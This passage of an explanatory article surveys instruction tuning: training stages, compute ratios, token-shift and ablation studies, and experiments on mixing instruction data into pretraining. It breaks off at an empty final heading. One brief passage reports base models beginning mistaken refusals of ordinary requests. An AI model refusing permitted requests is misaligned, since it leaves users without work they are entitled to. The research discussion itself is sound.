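# Instruction tuning and what tuned models can tell us about their base models

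## From predicting text to following instructions: the stages of training

Instruction tuning trains a large language model to do what a user asks. Developers take a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and train it further on instructions paired with good responses. Nearly every chatbot in use has gone through this stage and others after it. People who want to know what a model learned in the earlier stage, from a far larger body of text, often have only the finished model to examine and must infer the answer from it.

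A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again, building up a paragraph one token at a time. The choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt (the text a user supplies) can lead to a different continuation on each run.

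### The stages in order

Pretraining comes first. The developers start with random weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, and run text from web pages, books and code through it. After each batch they nudge the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and weights $\theta$, training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

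This formula has no term for questions, users or helpfulness. The usual amount of training text is 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

Many developers now treat the last part of pretraining as a separate stage, called mid-training, which uses less data, selected more carefully. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage for OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute published the training data and thousands of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), so researchers who study training often use OLMo 2. Mid-training took 5 to 10% of the computation used to train the base model. During this stage, the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, fell to zero. The data was weighted towards the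 best web pages, academic papers and synthetic mathematics problems. It also included some instruction data, so the base model had already been trained on instructions before instruction tuning. The version with 7 billion weights was trained on 3.90 trillion tokens in the main stage. The team then ran mid-training three times, on 50 billion tokens in a different order each time, and averaged the weights of the three resulting models.

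Pretraining produces the base model. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reserve that term for a model that has been pretrained but not yet aligned with human wishes. All later training is post-training.

Post-training normally opens with instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write the example responses, or templates turn old question-answering and translation datasets into instructions, or another language model generates the pairs. The training objective hardly changes. For an instruction $x$ with a response $y$, the loss is

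$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is next-token prediction again, except that the sum runs over the response alone. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains the reason: developers mask the prompt so that the model learns to produce answers and does not learn to predict what users will ask. They also make smaller nudges. For OLMo 2 the peak learning rate dropped from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining to $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT, a factor of thirty.

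Preference optimization follows. Here the data consist of comparisons: for one prompt, a person or another model marks which of two responses is better. That is easier to supply than a demonstration, since one can prefer one answer to another without being able to write either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model $r$ to give each response a score, such that the probability of response $y_w$ beating response $y_l$ is

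$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then adjust the language model towards responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and shifts the language model's probabilities straight from the pairs.

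The last common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks whether the final answer to a math problem is right, or whether code passes its tests, and training makes successful outputs more likely.

Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, a controlled study of the smallest OLMo 2 model, describes this sequence stage by stage.

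In the 2026 study, mid-training is followed by SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR, each starting from the final model of the previous stage. Some developers have run reinforcement learning directly on a base model, but most have had reasons to keep this order.

### One question, two kinds of continuation

Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a base model might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, in the RLHF Book's example, while a tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. The base model's continuation is reasonable because questions like this one often appear in lists on quiz pages. The same words could also open a forum thread, where a likely continuation is a reply from another user, helpful or not. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the company's base model GPT-3 tries to guess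 a pattern as "if this was text on a random webpage."

Real outputs look much the same. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, the model they had tuned from it. One prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story prompts in French, and InstructGPT began the story. Another prompt gave a few lines of code and asked what the list C was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped, as an exam paper would. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the contrast, though, and they report that GPT-3, whose continuations vary from sample to sample, does answer the question about the code roughly half the time.

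A base model sometimes continues after giving the answer. Lambert prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, tuned from that base model, produced Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

A user can often get an answer from a base model by writing a prompt whose most likely continuation is the answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, set the standard terms for this. Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction and no worked examples. One-shot prompting adds a single example, and few-shot prompting adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. None of the three involves further training, so the model's weights stay the same. In the paper's illustration, reproduced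 in *The Prompt Report* (2024), the prompt opens with the line "Translate English to French", continues with "sea otter => loutre de mer", and ends with "cheese =>". The pattern makes a French word the likely continuation. Without a pattern, the model may not do what was asked. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin take from early work with GPT models, a prompt asking for a French translation of "The small dog" produced an English sentence about the dog crossing the road. The benefit of examples varies by task. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several.

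Tuned models use a prompt format called the chat template. Before a user's message reaches the model, software adds special tokens that mark the start and end of the user's turn, followed by a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there until it produces a token that ends the reply. Developers format the examples for instruction tuning in the same way, so the model learns to answer after these markers. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* stresses that a chat in this form is still only a sequence of tokens. Even models tuned from the same base model can use different markers, as do Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which both come from Mistral-7B.

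### Where instruction tuning came from

In 2020, GPT-3 made prompting the usual way to use a language model. The following year, two groups tried training on instructions instead. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) coined the term "instruction tuning" in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They trained a base model with 137 billion weights on more than 60 existing language datasets rewritten as instructions, then tested the resulting model, FLAN, on types of task it had not been trained on. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reported a similar result for T0, which often outperformed models many times its size. In both cases, training on some tasks improved performance on others.

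InstructGPT (2022) was trained on requests from actual customers. About 40 contractors wrote or ranked responses, and training used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt to make it follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets, and the resulting models did about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt. They attribute this partly to the datasets' focus on classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

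OpenAI's announcement *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues that tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because a procedure that uses less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining has little room to teach new ones. This interpretation has been influential.

### How large each stage is

The compute figures for InstructGPT support the 2% figure. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computation, while SFT took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. Together, the two later stages used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining, and SFT alone used 0.13%.

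The gap can be even wider when counted in tokens. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, uses character counts to estimate that OLMo 2's SFT data contains about 0.65 billion tokens, against 4 trillion in pretraining, or roughly one SFT token for every 6,000 pretraining tokens. Arcee AI's page for *Trinity-Large-Preview*, which the company calls "lightly post-trained", lists 20 billion tokens of instruction tuning after 17 trillion of pretraining, or one for every 850. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects totals for the whole of post-training in two other open models.

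| Model | Tokens up to the base model | Tokens afterwards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion (without mid-training) | 0.65 billion (SFT only) | 1 : 6,100 |
| Trinity Large Preview | 17 trillion | 20 billion (instruction tuning) | 1 : 850 |
| SmolLM3 | 11.2 trillion | 37.5 billion (all post-training) | 1 : 300 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.08 trillion | 45 billion (all post-training) | 1 : 135 |

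These ratios compare the sizes of the datasets, but developers often train on a tuning dataset several times (16 times for InstructGPT). The ratios are also a poor guide to how the largest companies divide their computation today. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. In these estimates, pretraining fell from 67% of the companies' computation in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% to 55%. Pretraining still uses by far the most text. But OpenAI's 2022 argument depended on post-training needing little computation, which is no longer true of these companies' newest models. Instruction tuning itself may still use only a small share, since the growth is mostly in reinforcement learning.

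### Four inferences about the base model

People who study or discuss language models regularly move between a tuned model and its base model in one of four ways:

- The tuned model succeeds at a task, so the base model could already do it.
- The tuned model fails at a task, so the base model lacks the ability.
- The base model fails at a task, so pretraining did not supply the ability.
- The tuned model behaves in some way, so pretraining taught it to.

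InstructGPT shows that inferences about a base model's abilities differ in strength. It could write a story in French although more than 96% of its tuning data was in English. The French almost certainly came from pretraining, so inferring that the base model also had this ability looks safe. The same inference would look less safe for a skill that a company had trained for months with reinforcement learning. Inferring from a tuned model's failure that the base model lacks an ability is riskier, since an early version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3, its base model, on several reading and translation tests. A base model's own failures can also be misleading evidence, because someone who saw GPT-3 respond to a question about code with only four multiple-choice options might have concluded that it could not explain the code, when a second try would have produced an explanation about half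 the time.

Behaviour is harder to trace. InstructGPT, for example, tended to hedge. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned that preference and passed it on. If they are right, a user who blamed the hedging on internet text or the SFT examples would have the wrong stage.

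That last confusion is easy to fall into because a model labelled "instruct" has usually had much more than instruction tuning. OLMo 2 Instruct has had SFT, DPO and RLVR, so comparing it with its base model measures the combined effect of all three. Researchers can at least test OLMo 2's intermediate checkpoints, but most companies publish none. Training recipes have also become more complicated. Lambert describes a pattern from 2026 in which developers tune several specialist models separately, then train one final model on the specialists' outputs.

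## What instruction tuning changes in the model

Instruction tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but computes it only on the response. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express the difference as a weight on each token. Every token has weight 1 in pretraining and mid-training, while in instruction tuning response tokens have weight 1 and instruction tokens have weight 0. The instruction still affects the loss because the probability of each response token depends on all the tokens before it.

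### One training step

In an invented example, the instruction is "What do bees make?" and the response is "Honey". To keep the arithmetic short, the base model here has only four possible continuations, each starting with a different token.

| Continuation | Base model | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another quiz question | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| A list of multiple-choice options | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
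| A remark from another forum user | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| "Honey" | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

The loss at the start is $-\ln 0.10$, or 2.30. The network computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is $p - 1$ for the right token and $p$ for any other, where $p$ is the token's probability. A training step moves against the slope. With a step size of 1, the score for "Honey" rises by 0.90 and the other scores fall by 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15, so the score of the most likely wrong token falls the most. The loss drops to 1.27. The loss for a longer response has one such term for every token, including the token that ends the response, so the model also learns to stop.

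Real training changes the scores only indirectly, by making far smaller changes to the weights. Every prompt runs through the same weights, so a training step on the question about bees also slightly changes how the model responds to other questions.

Some researchers dispute giving the instruction tokens zero weight in the loss. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, trained models on these tokens as well. This helped most when the instructions were long and the responses short, or when there were few training examples. The resulting models fitted their training responses less closely and predicted responses from another dataset better, which suggests that ordinary instruction tuning had overfitted. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes separate weights for prompt and response, partly to reduce overfitting.

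### Which tokens change

In the invented example, tuning changes the first token of the reply. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how often tuning changes tokens across whole answers in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token.

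Across more than 1,000 questions, Llama 2 7B and its chat version ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions. At 92.2% of positions, the chat model's token was among the base model's top three. A position counted as shifted only if the token ranked fourth or lower in the base model, and about 5 to 7% of positions were shifted in three pairs of 7B models. Two of the tuned models, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, had been through SFT but not RLHF, so the low figure does not depend on RLHF.

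The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic or safety-related: "Thank", "However", "Here", "cannot", "sorry", and the start of "Remember", which tends to open a closing reminder. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model agreed with the tuned model on the word "Chihuahua" and on the animal's weight and length. Shifts were most common early in an answer. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice ranked on average within the base model's top five, and near the end the base model often gave it a probability close to 1.

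These numbers show only that once an answer is under way, the base model mostly continues it as the tuned model would, because the method always has the base model continue an answer that the tuned model has begun. Lin and colleagues found, for instance, that a base model could go on to answer fluently after the words "Thank you for asking! The". If disagreements fell at random, a base model working alone would match the tuned model's first ten tokens only about 8% of the time ($0.777^{10}$), but they cluster at the start, where a single token can determine whether the text becomes an answer or a list of quiz questions.

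A tuned model and its base model can have the same first choice for the next word but spread probability very differently. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares Qwen models on the phrase "I wish I could". The tuned model concentrated its probability on a few words such as "help" and "provide", while the base model spread it over a wider range that included "control" and "erase".

Later experiments tested the claim about style by changing some of the words in a base model's answers. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a base model with 70 billion weights wrote the answers, but a tuned model with 8 billion weights supplied a single word wherever the base model's top choice had a low probability. A few stylistic words were enough to push the base model into the narrow range of continuations typical of tuned models. This is better evidence than a count of shifted tokens because it shows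 that these words affect the text that follows.

Other work applies the token comparison to reinforcement learning. *The Imitation Game* (2026) uses Lin and colleagues' method on reasoning and mathematics problems and reports that GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the base model's distribution much less than SFT does. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examines the positions where reinforcement learning changed Qwen2.5-32B most and finds that the tokens the trained model favoured there mostly ranked high in the base model already. However, a small shift in tokens does not show whether the model has gained an ability, and *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning may be less superficial than the earlier results on chat models suggest.

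### How little training it takes

Even if instruction tuning changes few tokens, choosing which ones to change might be hard. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with chess in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but finding the other 5% could take all of the strong program's skill. They tested whether the same is true of instruction following by removing parts of instruction tuning and checking how much instruction following remained.

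A language model judged each altered model's answers against those of a model tuned in the ordinary way on LIMA, a set of 1,030 instructions with carefully chosen responses. The results were corrected for length, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

| Change to the base model | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B (February 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Training on responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
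| Training on math word problems only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Training on poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Training on Python snippets only | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Training on recipes only | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Training on chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | – |

Training on responses alone replaces every instruction with an empty string. The model never sees which response belongs to which request, so it cannot learn the pairing from the data, but it comes close to the yardstick. This doesn't seem to depend on responses that restate the request. Slightly under 10% of LIMA's responses start with a restatement, and when Hewitt and colleagues removed most of these, OLMo's score stayed at 43.3%. Llama 2 still reached 41.8% with the meaningless labels A and B in place of the chat template's user and assistant labels, which might hint at what to do.

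The pairing must then come from pretraining, and a further test supports this. The test measured how often a model gave an instruction's real response a higher probability than a good response to some other instruction. The base version of Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time, and the tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. In the earlier example, the base model already gives "Honey" a higher probability than an answer about something else. But it gives more probability to quiz questions than to answers of any kind, and training on responses corrects that.

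Experiments with single-task training suggest that a model doesn't need to see the range of responses that users want. A model tuned only on poems, asked how the US states got their names, replied in ordinary prose about geography and early settlers. Models tuned on math problems also answered general questions sensibly, though often with the four hash signs and final number that end every solution in that dataset. Not all training data works, however. After tuning on chess games, Llama 2 answered almost everything with a chess game and scored no better than the base model.

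The rules test whether a simple change is enough. Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the base model's probabilities by those of a tiny rule-based model and rescaled:

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x).$$

One rule makes the token that ends the reply steadily more likely as the reply grows. Another penalizes any token already used. The last changes the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. For example, it lowers those of "I", "We" and "should", which the base model tended to start mistaken refusals with. None of the three rules depends on the request. The score fell from 24.4% to 10.4% without the rule about ending, to 14.3% without the one about repetition, and to 16.3% without the word changes.

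A crude change can produce some instruction following, but this doesn't show that instruction tuning makes an equally crude change. The rule-based model lost three in four comparisons to a model tuned on about a thousand examples, and Hewitt and colleagues call only one of the three answers they print really good. Meta also has not ruled out that Llama 2's pretraining data included instruction data, which would make all these results less surprising. The researchers therefore included OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately added any, and its results were similar.

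### Inside the network

If the base model already pairs requests with answers, tuning probably adjusts the network rather than rebuilding it. The network is a transformer, a stack of layers that each have two main parts. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

An early comparison found modest changes in both parts. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied Meta's first LLaMA model and Vicuna, which others had tuned from it, in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, and repeated much of the work with Mistral 7B. They first estimated how much each prompt word influenced the response. Instruction words influenced more of Vicuna's output than of LLaMA's, with scores of 1.56 and 1.27 on prompts from LIMA. Among Vicuna's answers, scores were higher for those that followed the instruction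 than for those that did not.

Wu and colleagues listed the word pairs that each attention head links most strongly, then counted the links gained and lost after tuning. In the lowest 8 of LLaMA's 32 layers, 66% of the heads that changed with respect to an instruction verb, such as "write" or "classify", gained links to it. For common verbs the figure was 50%, as expected if gains and losses were equally likely. Mistral had a similar gap in its lowest layers, but the gaps higher up were not statistically significant in either model. In the feed-forward networks, the share of concepts useful for writing rose from 51.5% to 53.5% and for coding from 28.6% to 29.5%, while the share for translation fell by about one point. These changes are small and rely on labels assigned by ChatGPT.

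Comparisons of what base and tuned models compute, rather than of their weights, find the largest differences in later layers. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) measured how much attention changes when an instruction precedes a sentence. The effect faded in the deeper layers of LLaMA but grew in those of Vicuna and Alpaca, which were both tuned from LLaMA. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found much the same in a newer model, Gemma 2 9B. Its base and tuned versions diverged in the later layers when given instructions but stayed similar throughout when given ordinary web text.

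The two sets of findings are compatible, since a small change in how early layers handle the word "classify" may have its main effect in later layers. The result on web text matters more for learning about a base model from a tuned one. It suggests that the tuned model retains much of the base model's processing and that the kind of prompt determines how much of it a tester sees.

Paired base and instruct models also have highly similar weights, according to *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). *Learning or Self-aligning?* (Ren, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that instruction tuning works well only if the model's internal knowledge stays consistent before and after. Few-shot prompting may rely on parts of the model that tuning hardly changes. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) identifies the 20 attention heads that do most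 to convey a task when the prompt describes it (description heads) and the 20 that do most when the prompt gives worked examples (example heads). The two sets share only four to seven heads in the Llama 3 models examined. Post-training appeared to move the description heads closer to the example heads and leave the example heads unchanged.

### Where more than style changes

When a model answers simple factual questions, instruction tuning mainly changes the style, and the names and numbers mostly match the base model's. Tuning changes more than style when something in the prompt competes with what the model learned in pretraining. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, gave three pairs of models with 3 to 4 billion weights a false statement followed by its own opening words: "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". A model can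 repeat the false word or supply the true one.

| Model | Short false statement: base | Short false statement: tuned | Longer false passage: base | Longer false passage: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The table gives the share of prompts on which each model repeated the falsehood. After a short false statement, the tuned models did so far less often than the base models, so here tuning changed the content of the answers. Tests of only the tuned models would have wrongly suggested that the base models also keep to stored facts after a bare contradiction, when they usually repeat the falsehood. The tuned models did not always replace the falsehood with the stored fact, however. Gemma's tuned version gave neither answer on 48 of 870 prompts, while its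 base version always gave one or the other.

The gap nearly disappeared when a longer passage presented the same falsehood with invented supporting detail. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models sceptical only of short, unsupported contradictions. That may be right, but the longer prompts also end with an explicit question and the start of an answer, so the two kinds of prompt differ in format as well as in supporting detail.

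Although behaviour changed a lot, the heads that mattered were mostly the same. Base and tuned models shared eight or nine of the ten heads with the most influence on the choice, and only two or three heads per pair switched between favouring the prompt and favouring stored knowledge. The connections between heads overlapped less, especially in Qwen. To check that the heads cause the behaviour, the researchers suppressed the five that most favoured the prompt. This reduced how often the base models followed the false statement by 31 to 83 percentage points. The drop was 10 to 34 points for the tuned models, which had followed it less often to begin with. Suppressing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The researchers infer that tools for steering a base model's heads should also work on its tuned version, which is plausible for models of this size but still a prediction.

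Base and tuned models also respond differently to repetition, and this difference goes beyond wording. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) asked 7 base and 8 tuned models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, to classify words as living or nonliving. Each word appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other words in between, and the earlier answers stayed in the prompt. The researchers measured the margin between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong labels. By the fourth showing, this margin had grown by 5.0 to 6.9 in the base models, regardless of how many words came in between. A gain of 5 multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 150. In the tuned models, the change ranged from a gain of 3.8 to a loss of 4.1, and gains usually shrank as the gap between showings widened. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger tuned models gained less, and the largest did worse with each repetition.

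Much of the base models' gain seems to come from copying. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots, only about 15% of the gain remained, and seven of the eight tuned models now did worse on repeated words. Disabling the ten attention heads most closely tied to attending to earlier occurrences cut the gain of Llama 3's base version from 6.9 to 2.6, but barely changed that of the tuned version (2.05 to 1.97).

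Ren and Wang consider it possible that a learned tendency to avoid repetition explains their results. The explanation is more plausible because a penalty on repeated tokens was one of Hewitt and colleagues' three rules. But it cannot fully explain the other experiment, because the longer false passages repeat the false word three to five times and the tuned models still go along with it.

The two experiments also differ in how far they isolate the effect of training. Ren and Wang prompted the tuned models in a chat template and the base models in plain text, so some of the contrast may come from the format. Pandere and colleagues gave both versions identical plain text, which removes that problem but tests the tuned models in a format their users rarely see. Neither experiment separates the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference optimization.

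## Why instruction tuning comes late, and whether it has to

The loss used in instruction tuning would work from the first batch of pretraining, so the reasons for waiting are practical.

### Reasons for tuning last

One reason is that good demonstrations are scarce. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *FineInstructions* that many instruction datasets contain only a few thousand examples, and that others recast academic language tasks using a few templates. Ordinary text, by contrast, runs to trillions of tokens. Language models can now write instruction data in bulk, which weakens this reason, but Patel and colleagues cite evidence that training on such data mostly teaches a model to superficially imitate the model that wrote it.

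A short late stage also takes little compute to repeat. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes how the Marin project made Snowball, an open model with 67 billion weights. After a single pretraining run on ten trillion tokens, the project tracked over 100 post-trained versions. The ancestry of the released version includes 14 models, and most checkpoints got worse on at least some benchmarks. That much trial and error would be impractical if each attempt required pretraining again. One outside researcher also tuned the same base model to work in a computer terminal, and another tuned it to specialize in coding.

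Leaving specialist data until fine-tuning is convenient, but it can make a model worse at the specialty. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares two ways of using specialist data on music, chemistry and mathematical proofs. Mixing a small share of the data into pretraining and then fine-tuning on it gave a lower loss in the specialty than saving it all for fine-tuning. Replaying general text later did not make up the difference. Pretraining a specialized model with 1 billion weights costs more than fine-tuning one with 3 billion, but the smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company with enough users might save money overall.

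Instruction tuning may also need to draw on something the model has already learned. If a model learns in pretraining which answers suit which requests, tuning should do little for a model that has barely been pretrained. In *CLASS-IT*, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) pretrained models with 100 and 140 million weights on 91 million words, roughly as many as a ten-year-old has encountered. They then tuned the models on transcribed conversations and on questions about encyclopedia articles. When they trained the models further on individual language tasks, some tuned version always beat the untuned one, but the gains were small and no version won consistently. Without this further training, there was no clear trend. These results only weakly support the idea, because the tests covered areas such as grammar and world knowledge and did not check whether the models followed instructions.

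Finally, later training can overwrite earlier training (catastrophic forgetting). A model that first learned to answer questions and then trained on trillions of tokens of web pages might drift back to continuing web pages. Song and colleagues observed a mild version of this while training a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They mixed in a varied text corpus, either steadily throughout or only in the first half, with the same planned average share. On held-out text from the corpus, the first-half model ended with about a quarter less improvement than the model trained on it throughout. Its gains on a science test lasted, so the overwriting was only partial.

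### Pretraining on instructions alone

Patel and colleagues tested whether scarcity is still a barrier by converting ordinary documents into instruction data. They started with about 18 million queries people had typed into chatbots, search engines and forums. A small model turned each query into a template by replacing its specifics with blanks. A search system then matched templates to documents that could answer them, and another model filled in the blanks and marked the passage that answered the query. At least 80% of each answer had to come straight from the document. A judge model then removed weak pairs, leaving more than a billion.

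The researchers then pretrained models with 1.8 billion weights from scratch on only these pairs, using as many tokens as for the models trained on the original documents. They also tried earlier methods that typically add questions and answers to the end of a document.

| Source corpus | Pretraining data | MixEval | MixEval Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 billion tokens | Documents | 17.8% | 14.0% |
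| 23 billion tokens | Documents with questions and answers | 19.8% | 16.7% |
| 23 billion tokens | Instruction pairs only | 31.7% | 19.2% |
| 300 billion tokens | Documents | 24.0% | 17.1% |
| 300 billion tokens | Documents with questions and answers | 27.1% | 18.9% |
| 300 billion tokens | Instruction pairs only | 33.0% | 21.8% |

MixEval combines questions from several academic benchmarks. Adding questions to documents helped a little, and training only on pairs helped much more. There is other evidence for adding questions to documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) cites an experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li added question-answer data to synthetic encyclopedia-style pretraining text and found that later fine-tuning worked better.

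These results show that instructions can come first, but not that this works better than the usual order. Patel and colleagues tested the document-trained model straight after pretraining, and did not compare their model with one pretrained on documents and then tuned. They also concede that standard pretraining probably predicts ordinary text better. Their method still depends partly on the usual order, because the models that wrote the pairs were built on instruction-tuned Llama models.

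### One objective with a changing mixture

Song and colleagues treat the separate stages as one possible schedule for a single procedure. At step $t$, training examples come from several sources $s$, such as web text, demonstrations and the model's own answers. Each source has a share $\lambda_{s,t}$, and the shares add up to 1:

$$q_t = \sum_s \lambda_{s,t}\,(\rho_{s,t} \circ \mu_{s,t}).$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\mu$ the distribution of completions for each prompt. Web text has an empty prompt. The next-token loss is the same throughout. Conventional training gives each source a share of 1 in turn. Unified training, as Song and colleagues call it, lets the sources overlap.

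Reinforcement learning fits the formula if the model trains on its own correct answers. Suppose it answers a question 16 times and 4 answers are correct. Each correct answer gets a weight of 16/4, or 4, and each wrong one gets 0. The update is then ordinary next-token training on the correct answers. If all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

To compare the two approaches, Song and colleagues trained a model with 124 million weights on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text and 510 million tokens of worked solutions to logic puzzles. Each puzzle asks which floor of a tower each person lives on. In the staged runs, the model finished pretraining, trained on the solutions for one, two or four passes, and then began reinforcement learning. In the unified runs, it trained on the solutions during the last fifth of pretraining, where they made up 3 to 33% of the tokens,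 and again in small amounts during reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues call the middle stage of the staged runs mid-training, but it is close to instruction tuning because it uses puzzles paired with solutions and computes the loss only on the solutions.

The table shows some of the models just before reinforcement learning. "Familiar" puzzles use kinds of clue that appear in the worked solutions, and "new" puzzles combine those kinds in ways the solutions don't.

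| Training so far | Loss on ordinary text | Mean of five general tests | Familiar puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 2.54 | 42.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Unified, most solutions mixed in | 2.54 | 42.0% | 52.0% | 1.3% |
| Staged, one pass, low learning rate | 4.14 | 38.5% | 65.2% | 2.1% |
| Staged, two passes, high learning rate | 12.36 | 35.1% | 87.0% | 1.9% |

The first row supports the idea that later stages depend on what the model can already do, because reinforcement learning would have had nothing to reinforce if the model had never produced a correct answer.

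At this point the staged models solved more puzzles, but reinforcement learning reversed the ranking. The best staged model, the one in the last row, then reached 24.5% accuracy on new puzzles. Its coverage, which Song and colleagues define as how often at least one of 16 sampled answers is right, was 73.5%. On larger puzzles the figures were 16.9% and 64.8%. The best unified models were more accurate on both sets, and also on puzzles larger than any in training. With the most computation they also had higher coverage, though staged training sometimes did better with moderate amounts. The comparison somewhat favours unified training, because the researchers compared the best of 25 combinations of mixtures with the best of only six staged recipes.

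Unified and staged training differed far more in retention than in accuracy. All five unified mixtures kept the loss on ordinary text between 2.537 and 2.540, while staged training raised it to between 4.1 and 15.1. But the staged models trained only on puzzle solutions in their middle stage. Real mid-training usually keeps general text in the mixture, as OLMo 2's did, and leaving that text out accounts for much of this gap.

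In a second experiment, Song and colleagues trained a model with 0.76 billion weights on more realistic data, with mixed results. The training data was for mathematics, with varied text making up 5% of the mixture. The model scored about the same in mathematics as a staged model (23.9% against 24.2%) and better on science questions (65.1% against 53.0%), but worse on the coding test MBPP+ (21.0% against 25.7%). After both models were trained further on coding, the one with mixed data finished ahead. Neither experiment included both mid-training and instruction tuning as separate stages, so they don't show how best to arrange a full modern pipeline.

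### When to start mixing

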